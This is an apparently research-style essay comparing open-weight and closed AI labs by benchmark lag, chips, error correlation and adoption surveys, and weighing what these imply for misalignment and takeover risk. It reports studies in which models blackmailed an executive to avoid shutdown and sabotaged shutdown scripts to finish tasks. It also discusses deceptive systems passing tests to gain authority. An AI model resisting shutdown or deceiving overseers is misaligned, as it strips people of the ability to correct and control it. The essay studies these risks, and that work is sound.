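A lag in months also differs from the gap in score to the best system available. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind on a composite index, because GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's score of 51 that much earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached 51, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged the record holder on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older record holder in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six months if the best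 estimate of the open model's score had to exceed that of the older record holder.

Epoch also measured the average gap in points, which was 8 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), or about seven months at 14 points a year. The same data therefore give a gap of four, six or seven months, depending only on the rule used to measure it. Epoch adds that its estimate may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models.

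The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI fitted a statistical model similar to the one behind Epoch's index to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models. It weighted five fields equally and chose its tests before seeing the results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 appeared to match models only two months old.

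CAISI's figures also show how that difference arises. It rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap therefore multiplies the odds by about 14. DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve about 7% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, but 98.6% of easy tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99.9% of the time. As a result, the two models look about equal on tests full of easy tasks. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 78% and 44%.

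*How far behind are open models* shows the same pattern in about 110 comparisons across 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, either deliberately or because the questions leak into training data, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap a user would notice.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and its hacking ability on par with Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025,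 so the gap had narrowed. But it warned that the comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the sharp jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

| Source | Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and closed models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
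| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The strongest open models of 2026 mostly came from China, so estimates for open models and for Chinese models overlap. Comparing models only by country, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, never by less than four or more than fourteen.

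Press reports have given a very different impression. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford's 2026 AI Index report as saying that the US–China performance gap "has effectively closed" and that the best American model led by 2.7% in March. Caixin Global (2026) repeated the figure. Percentage gaps are hard to interpret on a scale with an arbitrary zero. On Epoch's index, the original GPT-4 scores only 21% below GPT-5.5 Pro, although three years of rapid progress separate them.

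In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20. The assessment used few benchmarks, but its results don't contradict the coding ranking, because a model can lead in one skill and be months behind in another. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

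### Chips

The gaps are much larger when measured by chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
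| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceXAI's figure has the narrowest range, and OpenAI's is based partly on the electricity capacity it has disclosed. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are imprecise because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab, cloud customers and other products. The ranking may already have changed. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026, and OpenAI's threefold. If their chip counts grow at the same rates, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI around the spring of 2027.

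No comparable estimate covers a Chinese lab, but Epoch has studied one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Satellite photographs show when each building gained cooling towers, and blurred colours on the fans suggest they were turning. Analysts estimated the site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, and used company disclosures to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, calculate that this is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia,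 and attribute much of the gap to export controls.

A single site doesn't show a country's total computing capacity. Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips and can rent capacity abroad, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it. Even so, a difference this large is surprising when the lag in capability is four to eight months. More efficient algorithms explain some of the mismatch, as does distillation, where a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. thezvi describes Kimi K3 as "somewhat distilled". Both methods help a follower reach a level the leader has already shown to be possible, but they don't help it much in taking the lead.

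Chips matter more when a lab uses AI to do research. Two labs with identical models are not comparable if one can run twenty times as many copies, because the misalignment cycle depends on how much work the copies do. In that scenario, counting developers by benchmark score probably overstates how many trailing labs are comparable to the leader.

The supply of chips also limits who could join the leading developers, but Epoch AI judges that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A large cloud company or a government could therefore redirect existing chips to train a model, without waiting for new factories.

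### Paired results from autumn 2026

All the lags above compare released models. Three pairs of results from OpenAI and Anthropic give some evidence about the systems behind them.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method for solving 3-SAT must take exponentially long in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can meet a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer could check the proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

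On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, implies that nobody can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. On 5 December the companies announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and did not name the algorithms.

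These results are good evidence that both labs had systems able to solve problems that had defeated specialists for decades. They also suggest that neither lab was years ahead of the other on this kind of work. If each lab's proof of VP ≠ VNP had been equally likely to appear on any day of the year, the chance of both appearing on the same day would have been about 0.3%, so coincidence is a poor explanation. But a lab can hold a finished result and publish it when a rival does, in which case the second lab may have had its proof for weeks. The companies plainly agreed on the date of the December announcement.

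The pairs are much weaker evidence of parity. Solving a problem shows only that a system has passed some level of ability, and one of two systems that solve it may be far more able than the other. One lab might also have used a hundred times as much computing power. A second lab has an easier task if it knows that a first has succeeded, because it then knows that the problem is solvable and whether to look for a proof or a refutation. Anthropic's date of 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, makes this advantage unlikely for the 3-SAT algorithm, though rumours can travel between labs. The public record doesn't rule it out for the other two pairs.

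The examples are also a selected sample, because observers notice the problems that both labs solved but don't hear about a problem that one lab solved and kept quiet. The examples also come from mathematics and cryptography, where a computer can check the answer and AI has advanced faster than on open-ended research. They don't show how far behind a third lab is. A developer that published no such result may have been unable to get one, or may have used its chips for something else.

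### Whether developers are independent draws

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that developers' failures are independent. Researchers can't test this assumption for loss of control, but they can check whether models from different developers make the same mistakes.

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy. Their measure has the form

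κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two models of the given accuracy would show if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of about 65%. If they in fact agree on 75% of questions, κ is about 0.28. The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option and not only their final answers.

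Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for answer quality. Part of the first trend may come from the questions, since strong models get the easy ones right and fail together on a few that are hard or badly written. The second finding matters for safety because a lab that uses another developer's model to check its own gets less independent scrutiny than it would seem to from using a different company's model.

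Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same design, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when company and design differed. The leading labs' models therefore differ least in their errors.

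A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much correlation matters. If n observations each have a correlation of ρ with the others, they carry as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With twelve developers and a correlation of 0.1, that is 5.7. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 2.8. Nobody has measured ρ for dangerous failures, and a shared wrong answer in an exam is some way from a shared wish to avoid being switched off. But the calculation is a caution against taking twelve well-behaved models as twelve separate confirmations that a training method is safe.

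Tests of misbehaviour are more relevant to this count. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers, giving each control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, run 100 times per model, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and meant to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

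Models from five developers blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs, but this is weaker evidence of a common flaw than it appears. The researchers deliberately left the models few ways to protect themselves except blackmail, which partly explains why different systems acted alike. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original setup, and in an adapted version they blackmailed the executive in only 9% and 1% of runs. Rates therefore varied more among OpenAI's models than among the five developers. The models tested are also more than a year old.

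Later work found more variation between models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, from Palisade Research, ran more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked on simple problems and were warned that their machine was about to shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script to finish the task, even when instructed not to interfere. In the worst case, sabotage occurred in 97% of runs, while other models did it rarely or not at all. Developers can evidently get different results from broadly similar methods.

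Their safeguards also differ. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack with planted instructions than other open-weight models but easier than the closed American ones. Using a single value of p for every developer is therefore also too simple.

Distillation might make developers' systems more alike by passing one model's flaws to another. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested this by prompting a model to love owls and having it generate only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%. The transfer worked only when both models had started from the same base model. A lab that distils a rival's system into its own separately trained one therefore probably avoids this hidden transfer, though its model can still copy visible bad habits. Developers who adapt the same open-weight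 model remain exposed to it, so a thousand adapted versions may count as little more than one independent system.

### Clustered scores and a runaway leader

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued on X that events had refuted the "doomer" forecasts, which he described as predicting that one lab's model would improve itself and leave everyone else behind. He said that the leading models instead had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He added that the race was dynamic and that this could change.

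The observation has held up fairly well. Fifteen months later, two companies were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, and the lead had changed hands in between. It is evidence that no lab had already pulled decisively ahead by then, but much weaker evidence that no lab can.

One reason is that the forecasts Sacks rejected didn't predict a large gap at that stage. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published four months earlier, a Chinese rival is only about two months behind the leading lab while AI is transforming that lab's research. The danger there comes from how much happens in two months. If a follower trails by a fixed number of months L and the leader improves by v points a month, the gap in points is

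v × L

At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points. If AI tripled the leader's pace, the same lag would be a gap of 14 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4. Writing about Kimi K3, thezvi makes the same point, saying that Chinese labs are fewer months behind than before "but the months are denser now". Scores recorded while people still do most of the research can't show how the lag or the pace will change once people no longer do most of it.

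Scores also cluster for reasons unrelated to capability. Strong models can score alike on easy questions despite differing in ability, as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did. Labs also have a reason to launch when a rival does, which makes public scores cluster even when their unreleased models differ. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had no general release, scored 57 on the exploit-writing test in CAISI's July comparison, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 38 for Anthropic's public model, Opus 4.8. Someone comparing only generally available models would have concluded that the leaders were level.

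Even a permanent cluster would only make it unlikely that one project pulls ahead, and perhaps that a single superintelligence arises. It would not prevent a misalignment cycle inside one of the clustered labs, and in the racing models it increases the risk, because a small lead leaves little room for caution.

### Popularity and the number of developers

Downloads of a model or app measure user adoption, but they are sometimes taken as a sign of how many rivals have caught up. In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and commentators took this as proof that China had drawn level. DeepSeek added one developer to the count, regardless of how many people installed its app.

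A low price can make a model popular even if it is less capable than the leading models. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A firm with an undemanding job would sensibly choose the cheapest, and the resulting rise in use would not show how close that model is to the frontier. Revenue is just as misleading, but it makes trailing developers look further behind than they are. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, yet their models are only months behind.

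Download counts for open weights also don't show how many developers have comparable systems. A server that fetches the same files every time it restarts can add hundreds of downloads, while a company that copies the files once to its internal network adds one download and perhaps thousands of users. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran them on rented servers, which made it a holder of the weights but not a developer.

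## Surveys of how widely firms and the public use AI

Downloads are a poor guide to adoption, so statisticians and pollsters ask firms and people directly whether they use AI. In 2026, published estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from 17% to 69%, mostly because researchers asked different firms different questions.

### Firms

The main American source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau draws on 1.2 million businesses and questions 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each answers once every twelve weeks (Simon Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until autumn 2025 the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Alex Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

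In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17%, though firms had not suddenly taken up AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the old question with a European survey, in which only 21% of firms using AI used it in production, while 35% used it in marketing and sales. Several early papers had taken the low American figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, but those figures mostly reflected the wording of the question.

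The new question probably still misses some use. The European survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition, which may remind firms of software they don't think of as AI. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. In early 2025, 7% of US firms reported using AI in production. If the European ratio held in the United States, 34% would have been using it for any purpose, twice the share the bureau found that November.

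Other researchers count adopters differently. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a corporate card company, on which businesses pay for AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* warns that Ramp's customers may be early adopters. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) also weights the Census answers by employment, which gives a much higher adoption rate because big firms use AI more. For example, if a firm with 91 employees uses AI and nine firms with one employee each do not, the adoption rate is 10% by number of firms and 91% by employment.

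| Source | Period | What counts as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Late 2025 | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | November 2025 | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17% |
| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
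| Census Bureau, new question | September to October 2026 | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| St. Louis Fed, from Ramp data | September 2026 | Pays for an AI product or service | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | An executive reports that the firm actively uses AI | 69% |

The rise from 17% to 25% in eleven months (17.3% to 24.6% in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*) is the most reliable sign of growth in the table, because the bureau kept the question the same. Firms had predicted growth close to this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to use AI within six months. Firms' forecasts for early 2025 were also about right, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

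AI use differs greatly by firm size and industry. Willison's averages for surveys up to early October 2026 are 41% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23% for those with one to four. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share among computing and publishing firms above 60%. Figures collected since 19 October may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones because, after an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" and added a note that this was the new name for AI.

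A firm can use AI without much effect on its results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

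### Employees and consumers

Gallup, a polling company, asks a nationally representative panel of US employees how often they use AI in their jobs. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp) reports the results of a web survey of 23,068 employees in August 2025, and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports results for 23,717 employees in February 2026. Gallup has since published figures for August 2026.

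| Use at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Daily use grew by 60% in a year, while the share of employees who use AI at all grew by 18%, so the 53% figure alone misses most of the change. Results also vary between Gallup's own studies. In October, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that a study by Gallup and two non-profit organisations found that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly.

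How often people use AI doesn't show how much of their work involves it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and they used it for 6.3% of all workers' hours. If AI users work average hours, they use it for about 14% of their working time, or five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues averaged only an hour and a half a week. Still, 6.3% is well above the 0.5% to 3.5% that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted for August 2024.

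Employers don't know about all of their workers' AI use. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports on a poll of American adults that Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research ran in late 2025. Of those who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it for work. Only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot. Many workers apparently use free or personal accounts, which surveys of firms and records of company payments would miss.

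The poll also shows how much question wording matters. About 60% of men and 54% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week, but when asked separately how often they used AI, only 39% of people chose "once or twice a week" or more. Some people may have used AI that week without thinking of themselves as regular users, perhaps because a search engine showed them an AI answer. These results are a year old, and usage has probably risen since.

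### Countries

Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted international figures, which measure the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Its *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts that share at 17.8% in the first quarter of the year. The Thai news agency InfoQuest reported in September 2026 that it rose to 18.8% in the second quarter. About 5.3 billion people are in this age group, so 18.8% is roughly one billion users.

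The United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3% and Singapore second with 64.3%. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). Its share had risen from 31.3% the quarter before, and "stalls" in the title of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) refers to its unchanged rank. The ranking is good evidence that adoption and developer proliferation do not always go together. The three highest-scoring labs of spring 2026 are all American, while no developer from the UAE or Singapore came within ten points of the leader.

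Microsoft estimates generative AI use from anonymised usage data on its own platforms rather than a survey, and scales the data up to each country's population, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and some countries receive a regional average. Microsoft acknowledges in *Global AI adoption in 2025* that no single metric is perfect.

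Microsoft also sells AI products and has an interest in showing that demand is growing. That interest doesn't seem to have inflated the American figure, which is far below the shares in Epoch's poll. It may have more influence on the presentation, since Microsoft publishes a "National AI Leaderboard" and stresses the widening gap between the Global North (28.8%) and the Global South (16.2%), both of which could encourage governments to spend on catching up. The ranking is useful for roughly comparing countries but less reliable for checking the total of one billion.

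### What people let AI do

The share of all working hours that involve AI is the product of breadth and intensity:

6.3% = 45.2% of workers × 14% of their hours

A wide-use scenario also depends on how often the AI's output takes effect without a person checking it. If this happens in 1% of the hours people work with AI, unchecked AI accounts for 0.06% of all working hours. If it happens in 50%, the figure is about 3%. That is a fifty-fold difference, whereas the share of workers using AI would only slightly more than double even if every worker used it.

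Published surveys provide little evidence about a. The nearest evidence is the 2026 supplement to the Census survey, in which Bonney and colleagues found that the scope of use within most adopting firms was still limited. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, 66% of adopters used AI to augment workers' tasks and 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Tabarrok notes that when the bureau asked how AI had affected total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, and those reporting a change split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

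Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace workers, and these answers are evidence that such replacement was not yet widespread among firms last winter. They are weaker evidence about how much authority over consequential decisions firms had given AI, because a bank that lets AI approve loans and moves its loan officers to other work would report no change in employment.

Ordinary users seem to delegate little. In Epoch's poll, 58% of users had looked up information with AI in the past week, 32% had used it for help with writing and 18% for technical tasks. Someone who asks for a fact still decides what to do with it. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reported that 86% of AI users in Microsoft's 2026 survey of workers said they remained responsible for the thinking behind their work. That figure reflects how people see themselves more than what they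 do, since a person who approves drafts without reading them could easily give the same answer.

A hospital or bank could grade its use of AI on a scale like Anthropic's, which records who directs the work, and perhaps note which decisions staff can reverse. Without such data, estimates of how close society is to a wide-use scenario are mostly guesswork, even with very good figures on how widely AI is used.

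### The argument from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that the pace of adoption limits the danger from AI. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people use it, so how fast labs make progress matters much less than how fast hospitals, courts and companies hand over real tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI takes over consequential tasks slowly. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Organisations are cautious partly because predictive tools have failed. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases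 that doctors already suspected. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion of testing on real roads had to be safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably on less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with consequential ones. They apply this to the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that seizes the world's resources because someone told it to make paperclips. A robot that took orders so literally would be switched off much sooner, for example when its owner sent it to buy paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them or ignored traffic laws. Organisations also keep controls on systems they trust, such as audits, limits on access and circuit breakers that halt a process when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will mostly do this without being told to, because badly controlled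 AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

They conclude that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, by which they mean that further research might show its true probability to be zero.

The argument is strong against "You get what you measure" and gradual disempowerment. Both require institutions to hand over a great deal of authority, and if that takes decades, people have time to notice the damage and change course. The recent surveys are mostly compatible with the argument, since firms' use of AI is growing by less than ten percentage points a year and few firms report lost jobs. But they don't test it directly, because it is about consequential tasks. According to Kent Applied, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all firms. That would count against slow adoption in a high-stakes field if the AI were choosing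 treatments, but not if it were mostly writing appointment letters.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into how widely people use AI. They want measures of adoption to include how intensively people use it, whether it assists or replaces them, and how consequential the task is. They also call the adoption rate of new applications a key metric, because regulators could act too late if firms quickly adopted AI for consequential tasks. As of April 2025, they had seen no example of this.

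The part of the argument about trust is weaker for influence-seeking systems, which in Christiano's story behave well to gain power. A system that botches a shopping trip fails early, but a deceptive one would pass each test and earn more authority each time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and add protections outside the model. Developers may succeed, but standard alignment tests recently failed to detect deliberately misaligned models. The extra time from slow adoption helps most when a system makes visible mistakes.

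Competition might also speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor note that among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than Cruise and Uber, whose safety records damaged them. They contrast this with social media, where companies' recommendation algorithms competed for attention and regulators were slow to act. People know whom to blame for a car crash, but researchers still dispute the effects of social media feeds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble each case. The harms in Christiano's first story would be hard to trace to any one product, so that story looks much more like the social media case.

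### Systems that only their maker uses

The argument from slow adoption doesn't apply to an AI system used only inside the lab that built it. The evidence for that argument comes from hospitals, courtrooms and roads, where outsiders decide whether to accept a new tool and regulators can refuse it. In a lab, the developer is also the user, and can let an agent run experiments without a customer's consent or a medical regulator's approval. AI-led research at Anthropic rose to 26% within six months, which is extremely fast adoption for a consequential task.

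A trial on less important work also offers less protection at AI labs. A lab gives an agent more authority when the agent does good research, and a misaligned agent could do good research for as long as that served its goals. Competition also pushes labs to delegate more work to agents.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two replies is that many defences work whether a dangerous system has a billion users or none. Secure power grids, careful screening of orders for dangerous biological material and good network security would protect against an escaped lab model as well as a criminal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more generally that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them simply by improving its own design.

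This reply works well against a system that has to break out and seize resources, but less well against a corrupted successor that the lab itself releases. Slow adoption also affects defenders. A utility that takes ten years to adopt new software will probably be slow to adopt AI that finds and repairs its security flaws, while an attacker inside a lab can use the newest model at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity because defenders can search their own systems first, but this advantage depends on having the tools and the staff to fix what the tools find.

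The other reply concerns AI that improves itself, and the 2025 guide holds that the framework applies even then. By July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was defending it "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives, though he was not very worried about the prospect. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement to give early warning. They treat alignment as one defence among several and call for much more work on society's ability to withstand shocks. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

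The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, regards self-improvement as the main disagreement. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that calculations about slow adoption no longer matter. The dispute is therefore less about how quickly hospitals adopt AI than about whether a system with no role outside its developer could become able to get around hospitals, regulators and everyone else, which adoption surveys can't settle.

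The two sides have nevertheless agreed on some precautions in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a statement both signed and published in the magazine Asterisk. A summary of the statement lists keeping AI from autonomously controlling critical systems, independent audits of developers, and preventing unmonitored self-improvement. The first applies to users and the last to labs, so the signatories evidently did not think limits on adoption would be enough.

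### A billion users and the risk of takeover

Growing use of AI does not necessarily mean growing danger. In the one-lab scenarios, the number of users makes no difference to whether the lab loses control, so reaching a billion users would not bring an AI takeover closer.

In the wide-use scenarios, the total number of users matters less than the formula 1 − exp(−λU) implies, because the formula gives every user the same hazard λ, so doubling the users U nearly doubles the risk. As an invented example, suppose a billion people ask chatbots for recipes and facts, at no risk, while 1,000 organisations let AI run something dangerous, each with a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 100,000. The total yearly risk is 1.0%. Another billion casual users would leave it at 1.0%, but another 1,000 such organisations would raise it to 2.0%. A survey that reports only the total number of users would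 not show which kind of user had been added.

Most users also don't have the most capable systems. In April 2025 only about 4% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, and the rest mainly used weaker free models. User counts therefore combine people using very different systems, though the gap may have narrowed since.

Widespread use can still be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and wipes out data on a massive scale when it misbehaves. The danger in their example comes from one company's agent having access to so many devices. Heavy reliance can also make a faulty system harder to switch off. The share of people who depend on one system, and what they have let it control, would therefore be better warning signs than the total number of users.

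### How use affects the labs

Although adoption doesn't measure capability, it can increase it, most obviously by bringing in revenue. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $13 billion in August 2025 and growing 4.3-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached about $21 billion by December, but in mid-December it was $19 billion. Labs spend much of their revenue on chips, which they use to serve customers and to train the next model.

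The number of users is a poor guide to how much money a developer has for chips. In July 2025 ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers, about one in twenty of its weekly users. They each paid at least $20 a month, or $8.4 billion a year in total, which was 70% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time. If ten million subscribers left and a hundred million free users arrived, ChatGPT would have more users but OpenAI would have less money for chips.

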